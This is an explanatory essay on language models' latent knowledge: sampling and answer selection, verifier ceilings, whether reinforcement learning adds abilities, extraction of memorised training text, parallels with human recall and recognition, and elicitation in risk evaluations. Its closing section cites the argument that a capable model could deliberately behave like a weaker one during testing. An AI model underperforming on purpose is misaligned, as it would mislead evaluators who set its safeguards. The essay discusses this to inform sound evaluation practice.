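| Highest score from the probe, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |

If every sample was equally likely to be chosen, 13.3% is the models' average accuracy. Greedy decoding did much better because it avoids most of the improbable answers that sampling produces.

Taking the most probable sampled answer added another 1.1 points, roughly what greedy decoding lost through search failures like the one in the "Mary Jones" example. Majority vote did about as well, which makes sense because an answer's frequency among 1,000 samples is close to its probability. The probe added a further 1.4 points by using information from inside the model.

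A perfect selector picks a right answer whenever the samples include one, so its score of 44.3% equals the coverage. The probe scored 20.6 points lower because it sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a right one that the models had produced. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these right answers were guesses. Guessing can produce high coverage, as it would for the man who guesses US states.

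The last row should be compared with the probe's ordinary 23.7%, not with the perfect selector, which would score 100% if someone added the correct answer to every list. The difference of 8.3 points comes from questions on which the probe would have chosen correctly if the model had ever produced the expected answer. More samples might eventually supply some of those answers, but a better selector wouldn't.

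Gemma 2 9B had the largest gap between the probe and the model's own scores in the earlier comparison of answer pairs, yet it gained the least from selection. Selecting answers with the probe raised Gemma's accuracy from 22.7% to 23.7%, although a perfect selector would have reached 49.8%. Llama 3 8B, which had the smallest gap, rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. Ordering most pairs correctly is not enough for selection, because a single wrong answer with a very high score can be chosen over the correct ones.

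### Four ways to choose

The Volvo B58 question shows how much depends on the method. Gemma's samples included "Volvo" and several wrong answers:

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | BMW |
| The model's own judgement, P(True) | BMW Group |
| A trained scorer, the probe | Volvo |
| An outside check, such as a catalogue of buses | Volvo |

A majority vote requires only a way to tell which answers are the same, not a judge. Over many samples, the vote will almost always pick the model's most common answer. That answer is right if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones, but wrong if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. In Iyengar's example, voting raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 27% to about 43%, where it stayed while coverage rose to 98%.

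The model itself or another model can also judge each candidate. Iyengar analysed eight language models' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Adding more judges barely helped, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With 64 candidates per question, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

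A trained scorer learns from examples of right and wrong answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 32 samples per puzzle, majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the trained scorer 3.1%. These figures exclude puzzles whose samples were all right or all wrong, so they measure only how well each method selects an answer. Simple arithmetic is enough to check a Countdown answer, so the result may not carry over to factual questions such as who made a bus.

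A scorer that works well on one subject can do poorly on another. Iyengar reports that Weaver, which combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers, chose right answers for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it chose right answers for only about 43% of problems, worse than a single judge's verdict.

An outside check, such as a proof checker or unit tests, can select an answer without relying on a model's opinion. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so accuracy after selection is practically equal to coverage. Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They are weaker because a faulty program can pass them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar used a larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed the original ones. The original tests let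 through 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler.

### Why more samples stop helping

In 2024 Brown and colleagues published *Large Language Monkeys*, which made repeated sampling popular. They found that coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, kept rising over thousands of samples in mathematics, programming and formal proofs. When majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) chose the final answer, accuracy levelled off well below coverage.

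Iyengar gives an exact formula for a simple selector that picks at random among the candidates a verifier accepts. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones. Then

a = p × T (the chance that a sample is right and accepted)

s = p × T + (1 − p) × F (the chance that a sample is accepted)

success with N samples = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

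The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which rises towards 1 as N grows. The other part, a / s, is the share of accepted answers that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so sampling more answers can't raise the chance of choosing a right one above a / s.

In the earlier example with one right answer among twenty, where the model accepted 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, this ceiling is 26%. The formula shows how quickly accuracy reaches it:

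| Samples | Coverage | Right after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 40% | 21% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 26% |

Going from 30 samples to 100 raises coverage by 20 points but barely improves the selected answers. With a single sample, the verifier makes results worse because it sometimes rejects the only right answer. Iyengar found the same effect in tests of an agent that repairs real software. With one attempt per problem, the agent fixed 32.5% of the problems, but only 25.1% after a verifier discarded the attempts it scored below 0.5.

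The ceiling is lowest on the hardest questions, where wrong samples most outnumber right ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier and found that the more samples it had taken to get a passing answer, the more likely that answer was to be wrong.

Accuracy can even fall as samples accumulate if the selector always takes the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain why in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of n scores is then roughly

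μ + σ × √(2 ln n)

For small n, the mean matters most, so right answers win if they score higher on average. For large n, the spread matters more. If the scores of wrong answers vary more, one of them eventually beats every right answer. The two sides draw level at about

n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

If right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. Because such a small change in the scores moves n* so far, the turning point is hard to predict, and Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact peak. They also propose a rule for when to stop sampling that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores and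 assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers, which isn't always true.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A developer can also train the model to give the right answer first, instead of choosing among samples afterwards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This usually raises the model's score when it gives only one answer. Researchers disagree about whether the model has learned something new or has only become more likely to give correct answers it could already produce by sampling.

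Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared the coverage of models before this training (base models) and after it. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but can make them lose others.

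The base models' lead could come from lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning reaches the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argued that coverage is still the wrong measure. When it counted only samples with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, the trained models led at every number of samples. The two results conflict, although Yue's hand checks covered only a few dozen problems.

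Chen Yang questioned whether the crossings are real. Coverage at 50 samples and at 51 comes from the same answers, so separate error bars at each point can't show that two curves cross. With a stricter test, only one of nine trained models showed a crossing under the usual limits on answer length, and only narrowly. The nine included four models from Yue's study.

The length limit turned out to matter a great deal. Yang compared one small model, DeepScaleR, with its base on the same 1,000 problems:

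| Limit per answer | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | No |
| 16,000 tokens | Apparently, but the evidence is too weak |
| 32,000 tokens | Yes |

At the lowest token limit, the base model ran out of tokens on 31% of its attempts and DeepScaleR on 12%, so much of DeepScaleR's advantage at that limit came from writing shorter answers. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 samples. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

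Yang also found that, although the average hard problem became easier after training, the loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. This held across the models Yang studied. The base model solved each of two problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, a model called ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

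*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation that resembles majority voting. It argues that training helps when the most common sampled answer is right and does harm when the right answer is present but less common. A solution that appears 11% of the time could be the most common one if the wrong answers are scattered, or much less common than the leading answer if the wrong answers all agree. Training also can't reward a solution that doesn't appear. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training draws eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that the hardest problems give training nothing to learn from.

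The largest recent comparison mostly supports Yue's view. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) tested 20 trained models against their bases on physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more reliably, and solving problems that the base had finished and got wrong all eight times. These newly solved problems, minus those that only the base solved, added at most 2.1 points on any test. On closer examination, only about 5 of the 144 physics problems that seemed newly solved really were. Eight attempts are few, but this strengthens the result in one respect, since the base would probably have solved some of the "new" problems with more attempts. However, the method leaves out any problem on which the base failed to finish even once, and all 20 models started from bases that already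 reasoned at length.

Other work shows that reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model couldn't solve in 256 samples. Some became solvable during training, but the total number of solvable problems fell because the model lost the ability to solve even more. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect also depends on the starting model. Reinforcement learning improved both single answers and coverage over 32 samples when researchers applied it to a model straight from its initial training on text, but it only made existing answers more likely when they applied it after fine-tuning on worked solutions.

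In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by known rules, so they could check every step. On the two hardest groups of problems, the model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which its earlier training had never shown it.

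The length limit again explains part of that success. The problems were hard because the researchers chose ones whose ordinary solution doesn't fit into 256 tokens. With more room, the original model might have solved some of them step by step. But the combined steps were new, and when Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to simplify logical circuits, they found the same kind of shortcut.

The distinction between "new" and "already there" may be less clear than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model succeeds about 35% of the time. It has learned no new step, but a solution that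 an evaluator would probably have missed in 100 samples is now easy to find.

For the released models, most of the measured gain comes from answers the base model could already give. This supports the idea that a right answer among many samples can reflect a usable ability, since training often makes it the usual answer. The AIME problem that ProRL stopped solving shows that training doesn't always do this.

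### Counting memorised text

Coverage is the natural measure when the person asking can recognise a correct answer without help. For example, someone trying to extract a phone number from a model can check each answer by ringing the number, so one correct answer in many attempts is enough.

Researchers usually test for memorised text by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test can miss memorised text. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of a passage. The correct token ranked first at each of the next 36 positions but second at the 37th, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the passage. Given the correct 37th token, the model would have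 ranked each remaining correct token first. Sampling had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens of the continuation.

Their measure asks how many attempts, n, it takes to reproduce a passage at least once with a chosen probability P. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the coverage formula gives

n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

For the Pythia passage, 14 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The researchers can calculate q directly from the model's token probabilities, without drawing any samples.

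On 10,000 Enron emails, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% by greedy decoding and up to 9.0% over many sampled attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.1% and 16.1%. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk that someone extracts a passage in only a few attempts, because it counts the passage as reproduced even if sampling would produce it only occasionally. Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 attempts per email before the share of emails it was at least 50% likely to reproduce came close to the greedy 1.3%.

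Exact matching hides memorised text too. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on passages from Wikipedia. They also counted versions that differed from the original by up to five token edits:

| Passages reproduced | Exactly | With up to five edits |
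|---|---|---|
| By greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| With a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small edits uncovered slightly more than allowing less probable answers did. Strict marking of factual answers caused the same problem with "marble".

With enough attempts, a model might also produce text it has never seen. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails from outside the training data, counting a passage if the model had at least a 10% chance of producing it within the attempts allowed. Even with very many attempts, the rate stayed under 1%, compared with more than 5% for the training emails. Models can more easily produce short passages they haven't seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that greedy decoding reproduced 7.5% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles in OLMo's training data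 and 1.8% from articles written later, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. The Hits@k figures for factual answers lack this kind of control.

Searching for a special prompt needs the same control. An earlier method counted a quotation as memorised if a search found a shorter prompt that made the model produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and then a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

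The researchers also used unseen text to calculate, for whole books, how probable a 50-token passage must be to rule out predictability as the explanation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was sometimes as low as 10^−27. A probability just above that is good evidence that the model memorised the passage, but nobody could draw enough samples to see the model produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call a text extractable only if its probability is higher than that of comparable unseen text and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

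## Models have no remembered episodes

The students in Toronto knew the word "treason" long before they heard it on Tulving and Pearlstone's tape. A student who left it out of her booklet still knew the word but had failed to remember that it was on the list.

Tulving named two kinds of memory in 1972. Episodic memory is memory of events a person lived through, including where and when they happened. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as what "treason" means or who wrote *Pygmalion*, and people often can't say when they learned it.

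The classic recognition test measures memory of an episode, so its lures are wrong only because they weren't on the list people studied. An evaluator who asks Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58 wants the true answer, so "BMW" is wrong however often the model has read it.

A model has no memory of a study event. Training changes its parameters slightly with each batch of text but keeps no record of when a sentence appeared. Davidson and colleagues knew every sentence about Hoibalbali that their models had trained on, but they tested the models on whether Hoibalbali cures the disease, not on whether they had seen a sentence saying so. Something like familiarity may remain, because models tend to give text from their training data a higher probability than similar text they haven't seen. To detect it, a researcher has to find similar unseen text and compare the probabilities.

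### Learning facts without remembering events

A rare condition called developmental amnesia helps to show how much the missing episodes matter. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for remembering events. The damage dated from birth in one case and from childhood in the other two. All three had great trouble remembering what happened to them from day to day, but they attended mainstream schools, learned to read and write, and had average or slightly below-average factual knowledge.

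In 2001 Alan Baddeley, Vargha-Khadem and Mortimer Mishkin reported further tests of one of the three, whom they call Jon. His recall was poor, but he scored in the normal range on six recognition tests. He seemed to lack the experience of mentally returning to an event. At first he recalled little from newsreels about events he hadn't known of, but he recalled much more after seeing them repeatedly over two days. The researchers concluded that people may not need to recollect episodes to recognise things or learn facts.

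Jon is only one person, and his brain had most of his childhood to adapt to the damage. Still, his case makes it hard to argue that a system without remembered episodes can't have general knowledge. His recognition was much better than his recall on tests of things he had just seen, but he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. A large gap between recognition and recall on word lists therefore needn't mean a large gap on facts, which suggests comparing a model's factual answers with human results on general knowledge.

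### Answers that people recognise but can't recall

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard experiment. A person tries to answer a question such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" If she can't, she predicts whether she would recognise the answer, then chooses among Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart ran two such experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found the predictions relatively accurate.

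Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, used the same design with 32 students, who recalled 41% of the answers. When they saw four options for questions they had missed, they chose correctly 49% of the time. The wrong options came from the same category as the answer. For example, students asked who invented the wireless radio chose among Marconi, Morse, Bell and Faraday.

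Other studies have found both larger and smaller effects. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) gave 63 harder questions to 25 students in Norway, who at first recalled only 16% of the answers (*The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*). Umanath, Barrett and colleagues (2023) let people who had no answer choose between "I don't remember" and "I don't know", without explaining the difference (*Older adults recover more marginal knowledge and use feedback more effectively*). The last column of the table applies the usual correction for guessing.

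| Questions that people had failed to answer | Options | Recognised | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, first experiment | 4 | 49% | 32% |
| Nelson and colleagues, second experiment | 4 | 44% | 25% |
| Norman and colleagues | 4 | 34% | 12% |
| Umanath and colleagues, "I don't remember" | 5 | 48% | 35% |
| Umanath and colleagues, "I don't know" | 5 | 33% | 16% |

People do recognise some facts that they can't recall, but how many depends heavily on the questions. They can also tell to some extent which facts these are, since they recognised more of the answers they said they didn't remember than of those they said they didn't know. Recognition isn't always easier than recall. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, people got 59% of answers right in multiple-choice form and 33% in open form, but they did better on some questions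 in open form.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the models that Davidson and colleagues tested. Nelson's students recalled 41% of the answers and could recognise 32% of the rest, for a total of about 60%. GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the answers and, after correction, could verify 46%. The questions were very different, and the students chose among four names while the model judged one statement at a time. The model also reasoned before answering, which may have helped it to produce more answers. If the contrast held up on the same questions, the human results would lead us to overestimate how much a model knows beyond its single answer.

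### Invented questions as a control

In *Stabilizing Access to Marginal and Submarginal Knowledge*, Berger, Hall and Bahrick (1999) found a better way than the usual correction to separate stored facts from luck and new learning. They paired real questions with invented ones on similar topics, whose answers nobody could have stored. For example, a real question might ask which open-air theatre was home to Shakespeare's company, and its partner would ask the same about "Baruch's theatrical company", which never existed.

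In the study, a fact was marginal if a person could recognise it but not recall it, and submarginal if she could do neither. People who saw the answers for five seconds each could recall many facts of both kinds nine days later, so failing to recognise a fact doesn't prove that it has gone from memory.

*Multiple-choice tests stabilize access to marginal knowledge* (Cantor, Eslick and colleagues, 2014) tested 36 students on the same questions. The students first tried to answer without options. For half the questions, they then chose among five options without learning which was right. On real questions they had failed to answer, they chose the right option 58% of the time. Some questions were invented, with one option arbitrarily counted as right, and students who had failed to answer these chose that option 24% of the time. With 24% as the baseline, about 45% of the missed answers were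 marginal knowledge.

That share is high partly because the researchers chose the 84 questions most likely to produce this result. The invented questions also don't rule out elimination. A student can reject "Avon" as the name of Shakespeare's theatre because she knows it is a river, but nothing she knows helps her with Baruch.

The students then answered the questions again without options. They gave the right answer to 52% of the real questions they had first missed, compared with 3% of those that hadn't appeared on the multiple-choice test. For the invented questions, the figure was 7%. Since they had chosen the right option for 58% of the missed real questions, they seem to have kept about nine in ten of their right choices. They repeated only about half of their wrong choices on real questions. If right and wrong choices had both been guesses, students should have repeated them about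 equally often. The difference is good evidence that many of the right choices drew on stored facts.

A second experiment, with 48 students, also suggests that briefly seeing an answer helps people far more if they already have some memory of it. After half of their multiple-choice questions, the students saw the correct answer for five seconds. Two days later, they recalled 51% of these answers for real questions they had first missed, but only 10% of the "answers" to invented questions.

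### What a feeling of knowing rests on

People who can't recall an answer often feel that they know it. Hart thought that the mind could check whether an item was in memory without retrieving it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this idea to a computer directory, where a user can see that a file exists without opening it.

Koriat proposed instead that people infer that they know an answer from whatever comes to mind while they search for it, such as a first letter, a related fact or another name. A question that brings a lot to mind feels answerable, even if what comes to mind is wrong.

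Koriat (1995) tested this in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* by giving 36 students 95 questions, including many that tend to attract wrong answers. A question about the capital of Australia, for example, makes many people think of Sydney. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions to which more people gave some answer, whether or not they could recognise the right one. It predicted recognition when people's answers were mostly right, but was unrelated or negatively related to recognition when they were mostly wrong.

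Norman and colleagues found a weaker version of this. Students wrote down anything they knew about a missing answer, such as that the star of *Frasier* is balding. The more correct items they wrote, the stronger their feeling of knowing had been. Writing one incorrect item was also associated with a stronger feeling, but writing more made no further difference. The feeling predicted later recognition poorly. For a random pair of answers, one that a student later recognised and one that she didn't, the feeling was stronger for the recognised answer only about 55% of the time, and 51% when she could report nothing correct.

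In other studies the feeling predicted recognition better, though people underestimated what they knew. In one of Cantor's later experiments, people chose correctly among four options 86% of the time when they had said they would recognise the answer. When they had said they wouldn't, they were still right 54% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

For Gemma, the question about the Volvo B58 is deceptive in Koriat's sense, because the most accessible answer is wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to judge "BMW", it gave that answer a 94% probability of being correct. A model's high confidence score, like a person's confidence, may show only that an answer comes easily.

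### A place in the ranking is not a memory

A person gives no answer when none comes to mind. On the first test, the students in Cantor's study gave the designated answer to essentially none of the invented questions. A language model always ranks the possible answers, so it would rank "Roche" and "Globe" as the home of Baruch's company, just as it does for Shakespeare's.

Finding a right answer in a model's ranking differs from watching a person retrieve it, because the model scores all tokens whether or not it has learned anything about the question. Some theories of human memory also use levels of activation, but they give them to items that the person has stored. In these theories, a word can be active but not enough for the person to say it. Invented questions could supply the kind of baseline that Hits@k lacks.

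People sometimes have a second answer available. In their first experiment, Nelson and colleagues also tested missed questions by flashing the right answer on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then for slightly longer each time until the student could read it. For three questions per student, they flashed meaningless characters instead. The students still answered 18% of these questions correctly. The rate was 29% when they had first given a wrong answer and 5% when they had given none.

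The researchers suggest that some students had first thought of two answers and chosen the wrong one. This is the closest human parallel to a model ranking the right answer second. But the students learned before this test that all their earlier answers were wrong, so they could rule out the first answer and give the other. The same information would help Gemma much less. If "BMW" were ruled out and the other probabilities rescaled, "Volvo" would rank first, but its probability would be only about 5% (0.012 / 0.239). The human figures are rough because they come from at most three questions per student.

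### Recalling a fact changes human memory

Cantor's multiple-choice test raised later recall from 3% to 52%, although nobody told the students which options were right. Campbell found a similar effect in a course for 145 pharmacy students. Of the questions they had missed before the course, the students later got 42% right if the questions had appeared in a multiple-choice test in between, and 17% if they hadn't. Some of the improvement may have come from teaching on related subjects, but that would have helped with both sets of questions.

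Students can also learn false facts from the wrong options on a multiple-choice test (Marsh, Roediger and colleagues, 2007, *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*). When a psychologist gives one person a recognition test and then a recall test, the first test changes the memory that the second one measures.

Answering a question doesn't change a model's parameters, unless a developer later trains it on the exchange. An evaluator can ask about the Volvo B58 as an open question, then as multiple choice, then as an open question again, each in a new conversation, and the order makes no difference. This makes some comparisons easier with models than with people, but it also means that recalling a fact doesn't make a model better at recalling it later.

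Verification also differs from human recognition. When an evaluator asks Gemma whether "Volvo" is right, the model computes new probabilities from the new prompt instead of looking up where "Volvo" stood in its earlier ranking.

This difference is smaller than it may seem, because people also start from a new cue when they see a name, and if Koriat is right, they have no directory to consult either. But a woman who has just tried and failed to think of Shaw's name remembers the attempt, so when she sees the name, it may strike her as the one she was looking for. A model in a new conversation has no earlier attempt to connect the name with.

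### Lists in a model's context

One reply is that an experimenter can create a study event by putting a list in the model's context, the text it reads before it answers, and can then ask which items were on the list. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) did this with several classic memory tests in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and small models from Meta and Mistral.

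In one test, GPT-4.1 read 32 statements of the form "The [person] is in the [place]". It then answered questions about these pairs and an equal number of new pairs made from the same people and places. When each person and place occurred in only one statement, the model was right 99.1% of the time. When each occurred in two, accuracy fell to 91.5%. Psychologists call this the fan effect, where an item's "fan" is the number of facts linked to it. People show it too, mainly by answering more slowly.

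A well-known theory of human memory, ACT-R, explains the effect by treating each person or place as a cue whose strength shrinks as its fan grows:

strength of cue = S − ln(fan)

Here S is the greatest strength a cue can have. Going from one linked fact to two lowers the strength by 0.69, and going from one to twenty lowers it by 3.0. Studied pairs should therefore become harder to recognise as the number of linked facts grows.

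Cao and colleagues tested this with made-up names and fans of up to 20. GPT-4.1 recognised 97% of studied pairs with a fan of 1 and 99% with a fan of 20. Its average evidence for them, measured as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" over "no", rose from 6.6 to 8.3. But it also accepted more new pairs, 17% with a fan of 1 and 53% with a fan of 20. Cao and colleagues see a close match with ACT-R, but the formula predicts weaker evidence for studied pairs as the fan grows.

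The highest figure is also hard to interpret. As the researchers describe the design, each level had 20 objects and 20 locations, which make 400 possible pairs. With a fan of 20, the model studied all 400, so no new pairs were left to test. Either the new pairs at that level came from somewhere else or the description is wrong. But the increase began at lower levels, from a fan of 3.

A clearer result concerns the length of the test. All the questions were part of one long conversation, so each one added to what the model had to read:

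| GPT-4.1's answers | First questions | Last questions |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| New pairs accepted | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.83 | 1.92 |

The model became worse at telling old pairs from new ones and much more biased toward answering "yes". Its criterion, calculated with the usual formula, moved from about −0.3 to −1.4. The researchers compare the pattern to interference in human memory, but much of it is the same bias that made Qwen3-0.6B accept every conclusion. An evaluator who puts hundreds of verification questions into one conversation could mistake this change for a lack of knowledge.

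Other parallels in the study are weaker than they appear in its summary table. In a famous 1995 experiment, students heard "bed", "rest", "tired" and similar words, and later accepted lures such as "sleep", which they had not heard, about as often as words they had heard. GPT-4.1 accepted 11% of the lures, compared with 5% of other new words and all of the studied ones. The two smaller models accepted no lures. Cao and colleagues nevertheless count this as a similarity with people.

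GPT-4.1 became less accurate as the list grew from 32 statements to 40, which they also count as a match with people. People recall a smaller share of a longer list, but this test measured recognition. As they note, longer lists make little or no difference to people's recognition once experimenters control for things like the delay before the test. On that evidence, the model differs from people here.

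The larger problem is that the model can still read the list during the test, as a student could in an open-book exam. That probably explains why GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word wherever it stood in a 12-word list, and why replacing the names with nonsense strings lowered its accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.8%. The model's errors are failures to read a long text accurately, and they show little about facts it learned in training.

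Developers can also give a model an external memory, such as a file of dated notes from earlier conversations that a program searches when the user asks something. A note might record that the user asked about Volvo buses on a certain day. Such a note comes closer to an episode because it outlasts the conversation. If the search misses a note that is in the file, the information is almost literally available but not accessible. But a better search would fix this, and the notes contain nothing about the model's training. Neither kind of memory explains why "Volvo" ranks second.

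### How far a functional parallel goes

Calderon and colleagues make a more cautious comparison, which doesn't depend on episodes. They liken facts that a model recovers only by reasoning to words on the tip of a person's tongue, and a model's success on multiple-choice versions of reverse questions to the feeling of knowing. They suggest that recall may lag behind storage in any system that has to retrieve information under different conditions from those in which it stored it, but they don't claim that models work as human minds do.

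That suggestion fits the evidence on cues in both people and models. Students recalled BLACK when they saw the weak cue they had studied it with, and Gemini 3 Pro produced most of its facts when given the passage before the missing name. People and models can share this pattern without sharing a mechanism, so models' lack of episodes doesn't count against the suggestion. But the pattern concerns what happens when the cue changes, so it gives no reason to expect a right answer to rank second when the cue stays the same.

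The comparisons to the tip-of-the-tongue state and the feeling of knowing are looser. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, people are convinced that they know a word, and they can often give its first letter or number of syllables. The feeling of knowing is a prediction that they will recognise an answer, made before they see any options. Calderon and colleagues measured whether models could recall and recognise facts, but didn't ask them to predict anything. Their results therefore correspond to the recognition test at the end of Hart's experiment, but not to the predictions people made before it.

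Berger's paired questions would supply the missing step. A model would try to answer each question without options, predict whether it could pick the answer out of five, and then choose from the five in a separate conversation. If, among the questions it missed at first, it was more confident about those whose answers it later recognised, its predictions would function like a feeling of knowing. If it was just as confident about Baruch's theatre as about Shakespeare's, they would reflect only how familiar the topic sounded.

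## Does the gap justify elicitation in evaluations?

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people could do with it, whether or not its errors resemble human forgetting. It might ask how reliable the model's first answer is, what a user with a given budget can get from the model, or the most the model could do.

### Three questions, three scores

Suppose an evaluator gives three models the same 100 programming tasks, with a test suite that accepts only working programs. Model A solves 50 tasks every time and never solves the rest. Model B solves 20 tasks every time, solves each of another 60 in 30% of attempts, and never solves the last 20. Model C solves 10 tasks every time and each of the other 90 in 5% of attempts.

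| Tasks solved | One attempt | Five attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 38% | 70% | 80% |
| Model C | 14.5% | 30% | 99.5% |

A firm whose staff will run the first program they get should choose A, while a programmer who can make five attempts and run the test suite should choose B. Someone worried about what a determined group could do should be most concerned about C, even though it looks weakest on an ordinary test.

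The figures for repeated attempts depend on the test suite. Without it, the programmer would have to pick one of B's five programs at random and would succeed 38% of the time, the same as with one attempt. Even 100 attempts do not show the most a model could do. With better tools or further training, A might solve tasks it never solves now.

### The argument for elicitation

The case for elicitation in risk evaluations has three premises and a conclusion:

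1. A risk evaluation needs an upper estimate of what the model can do.
2. A model's first answers can fall short of it.
3. Evaluators can recover the shortfall without already knowing the answers.
4. So evaluators should try to recover it.

Developers use risk evaluations to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, and an underestimate could leave them too weak. Evaluators don't always need to elicit the most a model can do, though. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, considers what different attackers could do, given their skills, expertise and computing power. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot can't retrain the model, so evaluating the risk from that person doesn't require testing what retraining would bring out. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out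 that a failure to find dangerous uses is reassuring only if the evaluators are better at finding them than the attackers are.

No test of this kind gives a strict upper limit on a model's abilities, because a model may fail a task it can do if the evaluators test it badly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour sets no such limit unless the model cooperates, because a capable model could behave exactly like a weaker one. A success proves that the model can do the task, so elicitation can only raise the lower limit, and a safety margin has to cover any abilities it misses. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, calls for both elicitation and a safety margin in its example safety framework.

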